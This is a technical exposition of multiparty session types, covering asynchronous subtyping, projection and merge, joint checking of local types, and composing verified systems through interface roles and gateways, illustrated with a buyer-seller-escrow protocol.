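When messages wait in queues, an agent can also change the order of some actions. Asynchronous subtyping allows this. Take a simple purchase in which the buyer pays and the seller then sends a receipt:

```
protocol:        B → S: payment.   S → B: receipt.   end
seller's part:   B & payment.   B ⊕ receipt.   end
eager seller:    B ⊕ receipt.   B & payment.   end
```

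The eager seller sends its receipt before reading the payment. With a buyer that follows the protocol, a run might go like this:

```
1.  S sends the receipt, which waits in the queue to B.
2.  B sends the payment, which waits in the queue to S.
3.  B takes the receipt and S takes the payment. Both have finished.
```

The eager seller even works with an overcautious buyer that refuses to pay before it has a receipt. But if sending and receiving were a single event, the eager seller would deadlock with the ordinary buyer, because both would be trying to send and neither would be receiving. The opposite change, delaying a send until after a receive, can cause a deadlock on any network, because the partner may be waiting for that message.

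A send can move ahead of a receive only if the local type allows the same send after every message that might arrive. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (McDermott and Yoshida, 2026) describes a program that learns from P whether a computation succeeded and then tells Q to continue or to stop. After an error it always sends "stop". If its local type allows only "stop" after an error, a version that sends to Q before hearing from P can send only "stop".

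Such reorderings save waiting time, but they can change what the receiver can infer from a message. For example, the eager seller's receipt no longer shows that the seller has seen the payment, and the types do not record this difference.

No algorithm can decide asynchronous subtyping for all local types. *Undecidability of Asynchronous Session Subtyping* (2016) proves this for a two-party language with only labelled sends, labelled receives and loops. The problem is difficult because the checker must keep track of the receives a program has put off, and in a loop their number can grow without limit. For example, a seller that sends two receipts and reads one payment per round falls one payment further behind each time, so the checker never returns to a situation it has already examined.

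Some restricted cases are decidable. *On the Boundary between Decidability and Undecidability of Asynchronous Session Subtyping* (Bravetti, Carbone and Zavattaro, 2017) describes the ones known before it as extremely restrictive. Some limit the queue to one message, and others forbid choices in one of the two types. The eager seller meets both conditions. The paper also shows that the problem stays undecidable if programs may reorder messages but may not send fewer kinds of message or accept more kinds.

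Practical tools use algorithms that never accept an unsafe reordering but reject some safe ones. McDermott and Yoshida report implementations for Rust, C and MPI, a standard for message passing between parallel programs. A firm can also avoid reordering and use ordinary subtyping, which a checker can decide in polynomial time. Prokić and colleagues prove that ordinary subtyping preserves safety, deadlock freedom and liveness when messages wait in queues, if the original session is safe in their stricter sense.

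### Why separate checks are enough

Hou and colleagues base their proof on a relation called association. Let T_r be the type that role r's program follows. The types are associated with a global type G if

```
T_r  ≤  G ↾ r      for every role r in G
```

If every program passes its check, association holds at the start of the session. Two theorems then relate the programs to the global type as the session runs.

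Subject reduction means that if the programs' types are associated with the global type G and the programs exchange a message, then G allows that exchange, and the types of what remains of the programs are associated with what remains of G. Session fidelity means that if an exchange remains in G, the programs can make one too. They may use a different label from the one picked in G, since a program may leave out some of its outputs. For example, if the label picked in G is "offer", a seller that never has anything in stock can only send "none".

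The escrow protocol shows why association needs subtyping. Suppose the buyer has just rejected an offer. The remaining global type is "B → E: cancel. end", whose projection onto E is "B & cancel. end". E's program has not received anything yet, so it is still ready for both "pay" and "cancel". Its type therefore no longer equals the projection but is still a subtype of it, because E's program accepts more messages than it needs to.

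Communication safety and deadlock freedom follow. Suppose what remains of the global type begins with an exchange from p to q. Once both programs have finished any internal calculation, p's program is ready to send to q and q's program is ready to receive from p. p's program sends only labels listed in the global type, and q's program accepts every label listed there. The exchange can therefore take place, and the same argument applies to the rest of the global type. The session can stop only when the global type has reached "end". Every step compares one program with the global type, so nobody has to compare two programs with each other.

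Hou and colleagues treat sending and receiving as a single event. On a network with queues, the proof also has to cover messages in transit. Prokić and colleagues do this by giving each queue a type that lists the labels and data of the messages in it. Their system has no global type, but Masters and Yoshida start from one, and their result also covers queues.

Liveness is harder to prove, because a session can keep moving while one role waits. Keskin and colleagues measure how many exchanges can still come before a role that is waiting to communicate gets its turn. This number has a limit in a balanced global type. On a fair run it keeps shrinking until the role and its partner are both ready, and fairness then guarantees that they communicate.

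Keskin and colleagues prove that, whatever has happened so far in a session, the programs themselves can continue in a way that completes a pending send or receive. This corresponds roughly to liveness under full fairness, which assumes that anything that always remains possible eventually happens. They describe this form of liveness as the weakest of several in the literature, so a firm that deals with strangers might want a stronger one.

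### What the theorems assume

The guarantee for a whole session rests on these premises:

- Every role has a program that passes the check, and all the local types come from the same global type.
- Each program plays one role in one session.
- Each program keeps computing until it reaches its next send or receive.
- The channels deliver every message, and each channel keeps its messages in order.
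- For liveness, the global type is balanced and the run is fair.

In Hou and colleagues' system, deadlock freedom and liveness depend on the second and third premises, but safety does not. A program that plays two roles may therefore get stuck, but it will never receive a message it can't handle.

Their example has a global type in which A sends a message to B, and then C sends one to D. One program plays A and then C. The other plays D and then B, so it waits for C's message before it reads A's. Each role follows its local type, but the programs deadlock if a sender has to wait for its receiver. Queues would prevent this deadlock because the first program could send both messages without waiting. They would not help if the first message went from B to A, because the first program would wait for B's message before sending C's, while the second waited for C's before sending B's. A firm that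 ran the buyer and the escrow agent as one program would need a separate check to rule out such circular waits, which can also arise between sessions.

The premise about computing is necessary because the typing rules accept some programs that do nothing. To check a loop against a local type T, the checker assumes that the jump X follows T. The program μX. X consists only of that jump, so it follows every local type, yet it never sends a message. Type systems therefore require guarded loops, in which a program must send or receive something before it jumps back, and a checker can confirm this from the program's text. But the theory only assumes that calculations such as `inStock(item)` finish, so a stock lookup that never returns can block the seller even though its program passed.

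### How far to trust the proofs

Some early proofs of subject reduction used a simpler condition than association. For each pair of roles, the two sides of the messages between them had to be dual, as in two-party session types. In 2019, Scalas and Yoshida pointed out that this condition can fail under full merge.

The duality requirement fails for the escrow protocol. S receives "paid" from E after a sale and nothing from E otherwise, depending on the messages S exchanges with B. The exchange between S and E therefore has no single type when considered alone, so it cannot be tested for duality. The old proofs do not cover this protocol, although it works.

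Hou and colleagues sort 21 works by how they prove subject reduction. They judge the proofs in five works flawed, and all five use full merge or something more permissive. Six others use plain merge or a stricter condition, for which the old argument is valid. Two more keep full merge but also require duality, which makes the proof correct but excludes protocols like the escrow one.

Other researchers concluded from the 2019 findings that the approach itself was unsound. Hou and colleagues reply that the theorem and full-merge projection were correct and only the proofs were wrong, and they supply a new proof based on association. In the four projections that Masters and Yoshida proved incorrect, by contrast, the merge itself caused the problem. The field is small, and Yoshida co-wrote the 2019 critique, four of the five flawed works and the new proof.

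Definitions have contained errors too. The 2019 paper defined liveness so loosely that a lone program sending the number 5 to a partner that does not exist counts as live, because the rest of the session could change arbitrarily between the states before and after the send. Hou and colleagues correct the definition and name three later works that rely on it and may need revision. Keskin and colleagues found a similar flaw in another definition. A program that forever repeats the same send to a partner that has already stopped looks the same before and after each send, so the definition treated the send as complete although nothing had happened.

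Prokić and colleagues identified a gap in Peters and Yoshida's 2024 proof of deadlock freedom. The proof uses subject reduction to infer that if the programs are stuck, their types must be stuck as well. But subject reduction applies only when the programs move. The inference needs session fidelity, which the 2024 paper does not prove. Prokić and colleagues prove session fidelity for their own system and derive deadlock freedom from it. The gap does not show that the 2024 theorem is false.

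A proof assistant catches such slips because it checks every step. In 2026, Keskin and colleagues published a Rocq formalisation that adds about 14,000 lines to an earlier formalisation of subject reduction and deadlock freedom. It gives the first mechanised proof of liveness for multiparty session types, and also proves subject reduction, session fidelity, safety and deadlock freedom for the same system. A mistake in a definition could still survive, because Rocq checks only that the theorems follow from the definitions.

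The mechanised theorems cover fewer protocols than the proofs on paper. They treat sending and receiving as a single event, and they use plain merge, under which the escrow protocol has no projection onto E. Hou and colleagues survey other mechanised proofs about projection and type checking and find that all of them use plain merge or something stricter. Keskin and colleagues expect their own proofs to carry over to full merge, because none of them explicitly uses the properties of the merge, but someone would first have to extend the earlier formalisation they build on.

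The firms could instead change the protocol so that plain merge accepts it. After "accept", "reject" or "none", it would always continue in the same way:

```
B → E: settle(amount).   E → S: settled(amount).   end
```

An amount of zero means no sale. E now behaves the same way in all three cases, so it has a projection. The change adds a message after every failed sale and moves the outcome from the label, which the checker tracks, to a number, which it ignores. The mechanised proof still wouldn't cover a network with queues.

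### Vouching for a private check

The theorems do not depend on who runs the type checker, so each firm can check its own program privately, using only the program's code and local type. The other firms need to know the result but cannot repeat the check without the code, so each firm has to vouch for its own program.

When a firm tells its partners that its agent passed, it also has to name the exact version of the global type and the projection it used. It has to confirm that the program in service is the one it checked, that the program plays no other role, and that its calculations finish. If the checker allowed reordering, the firm has to tell its partners, because the eager seller is safe only on a network with queues. After an upgrade, the firm has to repeat its own check, but its partners don't have to repeat theirs unless the global type changes.

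The theorems require every role to pass, so one false statement removes the guarantee for the whole session. Which agents are harmed depends on who waits for whom. Suppose the escrow firm checked its agent against an old version of the protocol in which E never sends "paid". After a sale, the seller would wait forever, even though its own program is correct. The buyer never waits for a message from E, so it would finish as usual. The seller therefore has more reason than the buyer to demand evidence about the escrow agent's program.

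## Checking agents that share no global protocol

Checking each agent separately works only if the firms have agreed on a global type. Often they haven't, but each may have published a local type for its own agent. Someone can then collect these types, work out everything that could happen when the agents run together, and look for faults.

*Less Is More* (Scalas and Yoshida, 2019) builds a theory of multiparty session types on this idea. The theory, which later papers call generalised multiparty session types, needs neither a global type nor a projection. A type checker still compares each program with its own local type, but the guarantee for the whole session comes from checking the local types together.

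### Exploring the types together

A joint state records what each role still has to do. In the simplest version of the method, sending and receiving happen as a single event, so two roles can take a step together when one is about to send a label and the other is about to receive it. The checker starts from the full local types and follows every possible step until it finds no new joint states. The search always finishes because each local type has finitely many positions.

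The escrow protocol between buyer B, seller S and escrow agent E has seven joint states:

```
buyer                    seller                      escrow agent
send ask                 receive ask                 receive pay or cancel
receive offer or none    send offer or none          receive pay or cancel
send accept or reject    receive accept or reject    receive pay or cancel
send pay                 receive paid                receive pay or cancel
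finished                 receive paid                send paid
send cancel              finished                    receive pay or cancel
finished                 finished                    finished
```

The firms decide which properties to check in these states. When exchanges are single events, safety requires that if a sender is ready to send to a receiver, and the receiver is ready to receive from that sender, the receiver accepts every label the sender might use, with compatible data. Liveness here requires only that a role ready to send or receive can still do so in some continuation of the session.

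The escrow types are safe, live and free of deadlock. Scalas and Yoshida write these three properties and four others as logical formulas, which a program called a model checker can test by searching the states of a finite system. Programs inherit safety and deadlock freedom from the types if they pass their own checks and meet the earlier premises about playing one role and continuing to compute.

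### A seller that makes counter-offers

Suppose the buyer and the escrow agent come from two developers, and a third developer supplies a new seller. When an item is out of stock, this seller may answer "counter", a counter-offer that names a price for a similar item. Its published type is:

```
B & ask.
B ⊕ { offer.    B & { accept. E & paid. end,  reject. end },
      counter.  B & { accept. E & paid. end,  reject. end },
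      none.     end }
```

The buyer's published type still lists only "offer" and "none". The joint check fails right after "ask", because the seller may send three labels and the buyer accepts two of them. On a network with queues, the failure looks like this:

```
event              buyer                    seller                         queue from S to B
start              send ask                 receive ask                    empty
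B sends ask        receive offer or none    receive ask                    empty
S takes ask        receive offer or none    send offer, counter or none    empty
S sends counter    receive offer or none    receive accept or reject       counter
```

The last configuration is an unspecified reception. The buyer is listening only to the seller and can't accept the first message in the queue from the seller. It therefore never answers the seller or writes to the escrow agent, and both wait forever. A test in which the item was in stock would not have revealed the problem.

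The buyer's developer can repair it by adding a branch that turns down every counter-offer:

```
counter. S ⊕ reject. E ⊕ cancel. end
```

The joint check now finds eight joint states and no fault. The "reject" is necessary. If the developer treated "counter" like "none" and sent only "cancel" to the escrow agent, the types would be safe but could deadlock, because the seller would still be waiting for an answer after the other two had finished. A check for safety alone would accept this repair. The seller's developer could also solve the problem by switching off counter-offers for this buyer.

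*On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (Brand and Zafiropulo, 1983) gives an older example of the same problem. A user's program sends a request just as a server sends an alarm about a fault. The messages cross, and neither program can receive the other's. Adding the two missing receives removes these unspecified receptions, but the programs then deadlock, because the user's program waits for the result of its request while the server waits for an acknowledgement of its alarm.

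### Why checking pairs is not enough

It would be cheaper to compare the agents two at a time. An example adapted from Scalas and Yoshida shows why this fails:

```
buyer:          S & confirmed.   E ⊕ pay.         end
seller:         E & paid.        B ⊕ confirmed.   end
escrow agent:   B & pay.         S ⊕ paid.        end
```

In each pair, one agent sends exactly the message the other expects. But the buyer waits for the seller, the seller waits for the escrow agent, and the escrow agent waits for the buyer. Any number of agents can form such a circle, so the checker has to consider all their types together.

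### Agents that use only some of their options

Checking liveness takes more care, because a program may send fewer labels than its type allows. Scalas and Yoshida describe two buyers, Alice and Bob, who want to share the cost of a purchase. Alice gets a price from a store and proposes a split to Bob. If he agrees, she tells the store to go ahead. If he refuses, she can propose another split or give up and tell the store "no".

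The two-buyer types are live in the sense defined above, since Bob could always still agree and Alice could always still give up. But if Bob's program refuses every split and Alice's program never gives up, the store waits forever, even though both programs follow their types. Scalas and Yoshida rule this out with a stronger form of liveness, which the two-buyer types do not satisfy. It requires that every waiting role receive its message under fair scheduling, whatever labels the other roles choose.

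In the example, classical projection can't produce Alice's local type from any global type, because inside the loop she writes to the store in some branches but not in others. A joint check can still show that the types are safe and free of deadlock. With a joint check, however, the firms have to choose a strong enough property themselves, whereas every set of types that full-merge projection produces already has the stronger form of liveness.

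### What a joint check costs

Udomsrirungruang and Yoshida (2024) prove in *Top-Down or Bottom-Up?* that the number of joint states is at most the product of the sizes of the local types. In the original escrow protocol, the buyer's type has six distinct positions, the seller's has five and the escrow agent's has three, which allows 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 combinations, but only seven are reachable. For a fixed number of roles, the limit is polynomial in the size of the types, but each additional role raises the exponent.

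Udomsrirungruang and Yoshida prove that the general problem is as hard as any in PSPACE by translating logical formulas into sets of local types. Each set has one role for each variable, one for each clause, and a controller that reaches a faulty state exactly when the formula is false. A fast method for checking every set of types would therefore also quickly decide whether each such formula is true.

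Few real protocols look like these formulas. Checking is more often difficult because many agents can act independently. If a checker treated ten separate escrow sales as one system of thirty roles, that system would have 7¹⁰ joint states, or about 282 million. Udomsrirungruang and Yoshida conclude that starting from a global type takes less computation in many realistic cases.

Tools can often avoid visiting every state. Scalas and Yoshida's toolkit, mpstk, passes the types to an existing model checker, mCRL2. They tested it on four protocols with between 37 and 442,369 states, and each property took about one second to check. The times barely differ because the formulas that express the properties cover only complete exchanges between two roles, so the checker leaves much of the state space unexplored.

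In *Iso-Recursive Multiparty Sessions and their Automated Verification*, Giunti and Yoshida use their own checker, written in the programming language OCaml, instead of an external model checker. It computes the states in which a set of types can stop or begin to repeat, and looks for mismatched messages and deadlocks in those states. In one example, an authorisation server handles two requests of a certain kind and then stops, but its client may make any number of them. The checker rejects this combination because a third request would leave the client and the service it logs into stuck. Giunti and Yoshida also verified the checker with automated proof tools.

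### Adding or replacing an agent

A joint check covers only the collection of types it was run on. Suppose a carrier joins the escrow protocol and ships the goods once the seller has been paid. Even if the carrier's type has only three positions, the maximum number of joint states triples. The seller's type must also change to include a message to the carrier, so the earlier result no longer covers the seller. The new exchange could also complete a cycle of agents waiting on each other, including agents whose types have not changed. The firms therefore have to repeat the whole check.

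Replacing an agent doesn't require rechecking safety and deadlock freedom if the new agent's type is a subtype of the old agent's. The seller with counter-offers does not qualify because it may send a label that the old seller could not.

If a joint check succeeds, the firms can also use it to obtain the global type they lacked. Deniélou and Yoshida show how to build one from separately written machines that pass a compatibility test. The test requires every run to have an equivalent in which each message is received as soon as it is sent. The firms can then go back to checking their agents separately until someone adds a role.

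### When messages wait in queues

Detecting unspecified receptions and deadlocks is undecidable for CFSMs in general when their queues have unlimited length. Brand and Zafiropulo base their argument on a proof that uses the queues as the tape of a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. An algorithm that could detect these errors in all CFSMs could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which is impossible.

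The problem is decidable when every channel has a maximum length, and also for two machines with only one unbounded channel. It is not decidable for three or more machines with such a channel, because the third can relay messages around it. *Exposure to Deadlock for Communicating Processes is Hard to Detect* (1983) proves that finding deadlocks is still PSPACE-hard for bounded FIFO channels, but takes only polynomial time for bounded channels that do not keep messages in order.

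For many protocols, the firms don't need to explore the queues. Scalas and Yoshida prove that if a set of local types is live when each exchange is a single event, it is also live when messages wait in queues. The seven-state check of the escrow protocol is therefore enough for both kinds of network.

This shortcut doesn't help with agents that work only because of queues, such as the eager seller that sends its receipt before reading the payment. For these agents, the firms can choose a number n and check whether the queues ever hold more than n messages. If they don't, the firms have only finitely many configurations to explore.

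Some useful systems have no such limit. A seller that sends price updates without waiting for replies can get any number of messages ahead of the buyer. Lange and Yoshida (2019), in *Verifying Asynchronous Interactions via Communicating Session Automata*, introduced k-multiparty compatibility for such cases. It uses only the configurations reachable with at most k messages in each channel, and requires three things of them:

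- Eventual reception: the receiver can eventually take any message at the head of a channel.
- Progress: a machine in a receiving state can eventually receive something.
- Exhaustivity: a machine in a sending state can eventually make each of its possible sends without any channel exceeding k messages and without doing anything else first.

Exhaustivity ensures that limiting each channel to k messages excludes no behaviour. If a buyer and a seller each send two messages before reading any, the check fails for k = 1, because the first message fills the channel and neither can send its second. It succeeds for k = 2.

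Lange and Yoshida prove that a system with these three properties is safe with queues of any length, provided that each machine's choices don't depend on the limit. This is always true when each machine deals with only one partner in each state, as every role in the escrow protocol does. The original escrow protocol passes with k = 1. The version with the new seller and the old buyer fails because the buyer can never take "counter" out of the queue.

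No algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable k exists, so Lange and Yoshida's tool tries one value after another up to a maximum. Some safe systems fail the check for every k because one of their queues has to keep growing. The tool checked each example that Lange and Yoshida took from the literature, including models of the web protocol HTTP and the email protocol SMTP, in at most 0.16 seconds. It rejected a faulty version of a widely used server component from the Erlang programming language and accepted the corrected one.

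Lange and Yoshida also generated artificial systems to see how the method scales. The largest had 12,222 states and took just under 17 minutes to check. The number of transitions grew linearly with the number of agents and with k, because the tool skips alternative orderings of independent steps. But the number of transitions grew exponentially with the number of different messages an agent could choose from, which may matter more for agents with large vocabularies. These results assume that channels deliver every message. *Unreliability in Practical Subclasses of Communicating Systems* (2025) extends the method to unreliable channels.

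### When one agent may be left waiting

Some agents are meant to keep waiting. Suppose the escrow agent returns to its starting state after every sale to wait for the next customer. Once the buyer and the seller have finished, no agent can take a step, but the escrow agent has not finished, so an ordinary check reports a deadlock.

*Partially Typed Multiparty Sessions* (Barbanera and Dezani-Ciancaglini, 2023) presents a type system that allows a given set of agents to be left waiting and guarantees that none of the others is ever locked. In the paper's example, two users of a social network exchange greetings, and one of them needs permission from a third agent before replying. The third agent can handle any number of requests, so it is still waiting for requests after the two users have finished.

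The system describes the session with a global type, which an algorithm can infer from the agents' behaviour, so nobody has to write it. The global type may leave out some messages between the agents that may be left waiting. The other agents must follow it in all their messages, including those they exchange with an agent that may be left waiting, and each receiver must accept every label its partner might send. The global type must also be balanced, so a choice between two roles can't leave a third with something to do in one branch and nothing in another.

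The escrow agent that serves one customer after another meets these conditions as long as the protocol includes "cancel". Without "cancel", the buyer and the seller would still never get stuck. But the type system rejects that version because the escrow agent takes part after "accept" but not after "reject" or "none".

### Whether to believe a published type

The result of a joint check holds for the agents themselves only if they conform to their published types. If the new seller's developer left "counter" out of its published type, the joint check would pass, but the session would get stuck the first time the seller made a counter-offer. The same would happen if the buyer's developer listed "counter" as a message its agent accepts, but the program could not handle it.

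Mistakes in the other direction do less harm, because subtyping allows an agent to send fewer kinds of message and accept more kinds than its published type includes. A cautious developer might therefore publish a long list of sends and a short list of receives, but this makes the joint check more likely to fail, since partners must be able to handle messages that never come. It can also hide the problem with Alice and Bob, whose types include ways to end the bargaining that their programs never use. Firms that allow such lists need the stronger form of liveness.

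A developer can avoid honest mistakes by computing the type from the program. Udomsrirungruang and Yoshida give an algorithm that finds a program's most precise type. It can take exponential time, although they consider types of exponential size unlikely in practice. The other firms still see only the published type. An independent auditor could run the algorithm on the private code and sign the type and the program's version number, but the other firms would have to trust the auditor and trust that the developer runs the version it submitted.

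Without an auditor, the other firms can only test the agent. One "counter" that the seller's published type does not list would prove the type wrong, but no number of successful sales can prove it right, because the seller might make its first counter-offer only when an item runs out.

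## Joining two verified systems through an interface

A joint check requires a local type for every agent in the session, and separate checks require a global type that names every role. Both requirements are awkward when each party is a firm with several agents. A seller may run a sales agent and a warehouse agent, may already have checked that the two work together, and may not want to publish the messages between them. It would be more convenient for each firm to check its own system alone, and for the firms then to compare only the interfaces between their systems.

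An ordinary global type does not allow this, because it describes a closed system. It lists every role that sends or receives messages, and the safety theorems require a program for each one. In *Global Types for Open Systems*, Barbanera and colleagues open such a system by declaring some roles to be interface roles. An interface role sends and receives messages in the global type and has a projection like any other role, but the firm writes no program for it. It stands for whatever outside system the firm will connect there.

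In most software, an interface describes what a system offers to others. Barbanera and Dezani-Ciancaglini (2019), in *Open Multiparty Sessions*, point out that an interface role instead describes what a system requires from an outsider. Any role can serve as an interface. For example, a seller's firm could test its agents against a simulated buyer and later replace the simulation with a connection to a real buyer.

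### Two firms with private roles

The buyer's firm runs a buyer agent B and an approver A, and its interface role H stands for some seller. The seller's firm runs a sales agent S and a warehouse agent W, and its interface role K stands for some buyer. There is no escrow agent for now.

```
G₁  =  B → H: ask.
       H → B: { offer. B → A: check.
                       A → H: { accept. A → B: bought.  end,
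                                reject. A → B: refused. end },
                none.  B → A: close. end }

G₂  =  K → S: ask.  S → W: lookup.
       W → S: { here. S → K: offer.
                      K → S: { accept. S → W: ship.    end,
                               reject. S → W: release. end },
                gone. S → K: none. end }
```

In the buyer's firm, the approver A sends its decision directly to the seller S and then informs the buyer B. If S has nothing to offer, B sends A "close" so that A does not wait for a purchase to approve. In the seller's firm, S asks the warehouse W about the item before replying, and W holds the item until it learns the buyer's decision.

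Projection with full merge gives the two interface roles:

```
G₁ ↾ H  =  B & ask.  B ⊕ { offer. A & { accept. end, reject. end },  none. end }
G₂ ↾ K  =  S ⊕ ask.  S & { offer. S ⊕ { accept. end, reject. end },  none. end }
```

The buyer's firm uses H to describe a seller, and the seller's firm uses K to describe a buyer. Each firm can now check its own three-role system by treating the interface role as a program that follows that role's type. Both systems are safe and free of deadlock.

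### Comparing the interface roles

Barbanera and colleagues treat H and K as CFSMs, the automata with queues introduced earlier, and call them compatible if they meet three conditions:

- Duality: take every sequence of actions that H can perform and delete the channel names, so that BH?ask becomes ?ask. Do the same for K. Swapping sends and receives in H's sequences must give exactly K's sequences.
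- No mixed states: no state of H or K has both a send and a receive leading out of it.
- Determinism: if two transitions out of one state send the same message, they lead to the same state, even if they send it to different roles. The same holds for two transitions that receive the same message.

Apart from the empty sequence, the two machines can perform these sequences:

```
H:   ?ask    ?ask !offer    ?ask !offer ?accept    ?ask !offer ?reject    ?ask !none
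K:   !ask    !ask ?offer    !ask ?offer !accept    !ask ?offer !reject    !ask ?none
```

H and K are compatible because their rows are dual, neither machine has a mixed state, and both are deterministic. H receives first, then sends "offer" or "none", and receives again after an offer, so none of its states is mixed. The same is true of K, with sends and receives exchanged. Both machines are deterministic because no state has two outgoing transitions with the same label.

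Each firm can check the other two conditions on its own interface role, so the firms only need to compare their roles to check duality. Because the channel names are deleted, the seller's firm learns from this comparison that a decision will arrive after an offer, but not that the approver makes it. The firms do need to use the same message names. If one firm wrote "quote" and the other wrote "offer" for the same message, duality would fail.

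### Building the gateways

Once H and K are compatible, each firm replaces its interface role with a gateway, a program that only forwards messages. A mechanical procedure builds the gateway from the interface role by adding a state in the middle of every transition. Where H received a message from its own firm, the gateway receives it and passes it to K. Where H sent a message to its own firm, the gateway first receives that message from K and then passes it to the firm.

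```
H before            gateway H
BH?ask              BH?ask      then  HK!ask
HB!offer            KH?offer    then  HB!offer
HB!none             KH?none     then  HB!none
AH?accept           AH?accept   then  HK!accept
AH?reject           AH?reject   then  HK!reject

K before            gateway K
KS!ask              HK?ask      then  KS!ask
SK?offer            SK?offer    then  KH!offer
SK?none             SK?none     then  KH!none
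KS!accept           HK?accept   then  KS!accept
KS!reject           HK?reject   then  KS!reject
```

Each machine grows from four states to nine. A completed sale takes fourteen messages, because "ask", "offer" and "accept" each travel from an agent to its gateway, then to the other gateway, then to the agent that needs them. But nobody has to change B, A, S or W. The sales agent still receives everything from K, as it did when its developer tested it.

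Connecting the systems without gateways would take fewer messages, but S would have to receive "ask" from B and the decision from A. Its program would have to change, and the seller's firm would learn that the buyer has an approver. Barbanera and colleagues also considered a single gateway shared by both firms. They rejected it because the firms would have to rename channels throughout two systems that they had probably implemented separately.

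### Why the joined system does not deadlock

Barbanera and colleagues prove that if two systems are safe and their interface roles are compatible, joining them through the gateways produces a safe system. A safe system has no deadlocks, orphan messages or unspecified receptions, and the theorem also holds for each of these three properties separately. For deadlocks, the proof shows that if the joined system could deadlock, one of the original systems could too.

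Suppose every role in the joined system is waiting and every channel is empty.

1. Neither gateway is holding a message. A gateway that has taken a message and not yet passed it on is about to send, so it would not be waiting. Both gateways are therefore in states that H and K had originally.
2. One can reorder the run so that each gateway passes on every message immediately after taking it. To the buyer's firm, taking and passing on a message then looks like a single step of the original H. So B, A and H are in a configuration that the buyer's system could have reached on its own. The same holds for S, W and K.
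3. No message is in transit between the gateways, so both have handled the same messages in the same order. The compatibility conditions then put H and K at matching points, where one was originally about to receive and the other about to send.
4. If H was about to receive, then B, A and H are all waiting with empty channels, and the buyer's system has deadlocked by itself. If K was about to receive, the seller's system has.

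Both firms had already ruled this out, so the joined system cannot deadlock.

The result can be applied repeatedly to add more firms, since the joined system may have unused interface roles to which a third system can connect. But the result uses the narrow definition of deadlock, in which every role is waiting, so it does not by itself rule out a warehouse agent that waits for a decision after all the others have finished.

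### A deposit that never comes

Now suppose the seller's firm wants a deposit before it looks anything up:

```
G₂′  =  K → S: ask.  K → S: deposit.  S → W: lookup.  (then as before)
```

This system is also free of deadlock on its own, because K, the imagined buyer, always sends a deposit. The buyer's firm keeps its old protocol. If the firms skip the comparison and build gateways anyway, "ask" reaches S and everything stops:

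```
buyer agent B        waits for offer or none from gateway H
approver A           waits for check or close from B
gateway H            waits for offer or none from gateway K
gateway K            waits for deposit from gateway H
sales agent S        waits for deposit from gateway K
warehouse agent W    waits for lookup from S
```

All channels are empty, so this is a deadlock even in the narrow sense. A duality check would have revealed it, because K can perform "!ask !deposit" and H cannot perform "?ask ?deposit". After "ask", each firm's interface role is about to send, so each firm expects the other to move next. The gateways can't resolve it because they only forward messages and nobody has sent a deposit. Either the buyer's firm has to add a deposit to its protocol, or the seller's firm has to stop asking for one.

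### Mixed states and ambiguous messages

Dual interface roles can still cause a deadlock if they have mixed states. Suppose H can either send "offer" to B or receive "cancel" from B, and B's program only waits for an offer. Suppose K can either send "cancel" to S or receive "offer" from S, and S's program only waits for a cancellation. Each system works on its own, because H sends the offer in one and K sends the cancellation in the other. Once gateways replace H and K, every participant is waiting to receive a message. Gateway H waits for an offer from K or a cancellation from B, and gateway K waits for a cancellation from H or an offer from S. *Safe Composition of Systems of Communicating Finite State Machines* (Barbanera and Hennicker, 2024) gives a counterexample with this structure.

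Determinism matters because a gateway has to send each message to the right recipient. Suppose H may send "offer" to B and then "price", or send "offer" to A and then "terms". When H is a single machine that selects its own messages, the recipient of "offer" always matches the message that follows. A gateway receives "offer" before the message that would identify the right recipient. If it forwards "offer" to A and "price" then arrives, the session gets stuck because the gateway now accepts only "terms". *On Composing Communicating Systems*, by Barbanera and colleagues, describes two deadlock-free systems that fail in this way when joined.

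### Accepting messages that never come

Requiring exact duality rules out some safe combinations. Suppose a buyer's firm can handle counter-offers, so its interface role may send "offer", "counter" or "none". If the seller never makes counter-offers, the two interface roles are not dual, even though the extra option is harmless.

Barbanera and Dezani-Ciancaglini relax the condition to cover this case, using a compatibility relation that resembles subtyping. An interface role must be able to send its own firm every kind of message the other firm might supply, and it may also be able to send kinds that the other firm never will. A seller that makes counter-offers is therefore still incompatible with a buyer that cannot handle them.

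They also prove a stronger guarantee, lock freedom, which means that every role with something left to do can still get its turn. Their procedure interleaves the two firms' global types, inserts the forwarding steps, and produces one global type for the joined system. For the two firms without the deposit, it begins:

```
B → H: ask.  H → K: ask.  K → S: ask.  S → W: lookup.
W → S: { here. S → K: offer. K → H: offer. H → B: offer. …,
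         gone. S → K: none.  K → H: none.  H → B: none.  … }
```

This type omits options that can never occur, such as an unused "counter". Both firms' programs and the gateways type-check against it, so the firms can connect without rechecking anything. The result applies when each exchange is a single event. The proof also requires every program to include every send in its local type, although Barbanera and Dezani-Ciancaglini conjecture that this restriction is unnecessary.

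### When joining leaves one role waiting

Connecting two lock-free systems does not always preserve lock freedom. Suppose the seller's warehouse agent W closes its records only after a buyer has sent "done", and the buyer's agent B sends "ask" forever. H could receive "done", but B never sends it. In the seller's own system, W is not locked, because K could always still send "done". The buyer's system has no locked role either, since B and H keep exchanging messages. After the firms connect their systems, W waits forever. Barbanera and Hennicker use a similar pair of systems to show that gateways can break lock freedom even without mixed states.

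The 2019 theorem covers only balanced global types, so the example does not contradict it. The seller's protocol is not balanced, because any number of "ask" messages can come before W's next turn. Firms that want lock freedom therefore have to check that their own protocols are balanced before they connect.

*On Composing Communicating Systems* works out what happens without queues, when sending and receiving are a single event. The answer depends on who chooses the message:

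- If the sender chooses alone, compatible interfaces preserve deadlock freedom. They also preserve strong lock freedom, in which a role that has something to do gets its turn in every complete run. Ordinary lock freedom survives if no state of either interface role has more than one transition leading out of it. H and K fail this condition because they allow a choice between "offer" and "none".
- If sender and receiver settle on a message together, even deadlock freedom requires interface roles without choices. Suppose K may send "accept" or "reject" and S takes only "accept". On their own, K and S agree on "accept". But a gateway that has already taken "reject" from the other firm has nothing else to deliver.

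The second case is less relevant to agents that communicate over a network, because they usually send without waiting for agreement. But it shows that a proof for one kind of communication may not hold for another.

### Three firms and more

Joining systems two at a time can produce only tree-shaped networks. A buyer's firm, a seller's firm and an escrow firm that all deal with one another form a triangle, so the theorem for two systems does not cover them.

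Closed loops can cause deadlock even between two firms. In an example by Barbanera and Dezani-Ciancaglini, one system has two roles, p and h, and the other has k and s. Role p sends a single message to h, and k sends the same message to s. Connecting h with k is safe. If the firms also connect p with s, all four roles become gateways, and each waits for a message from the one before it, so none can send first.

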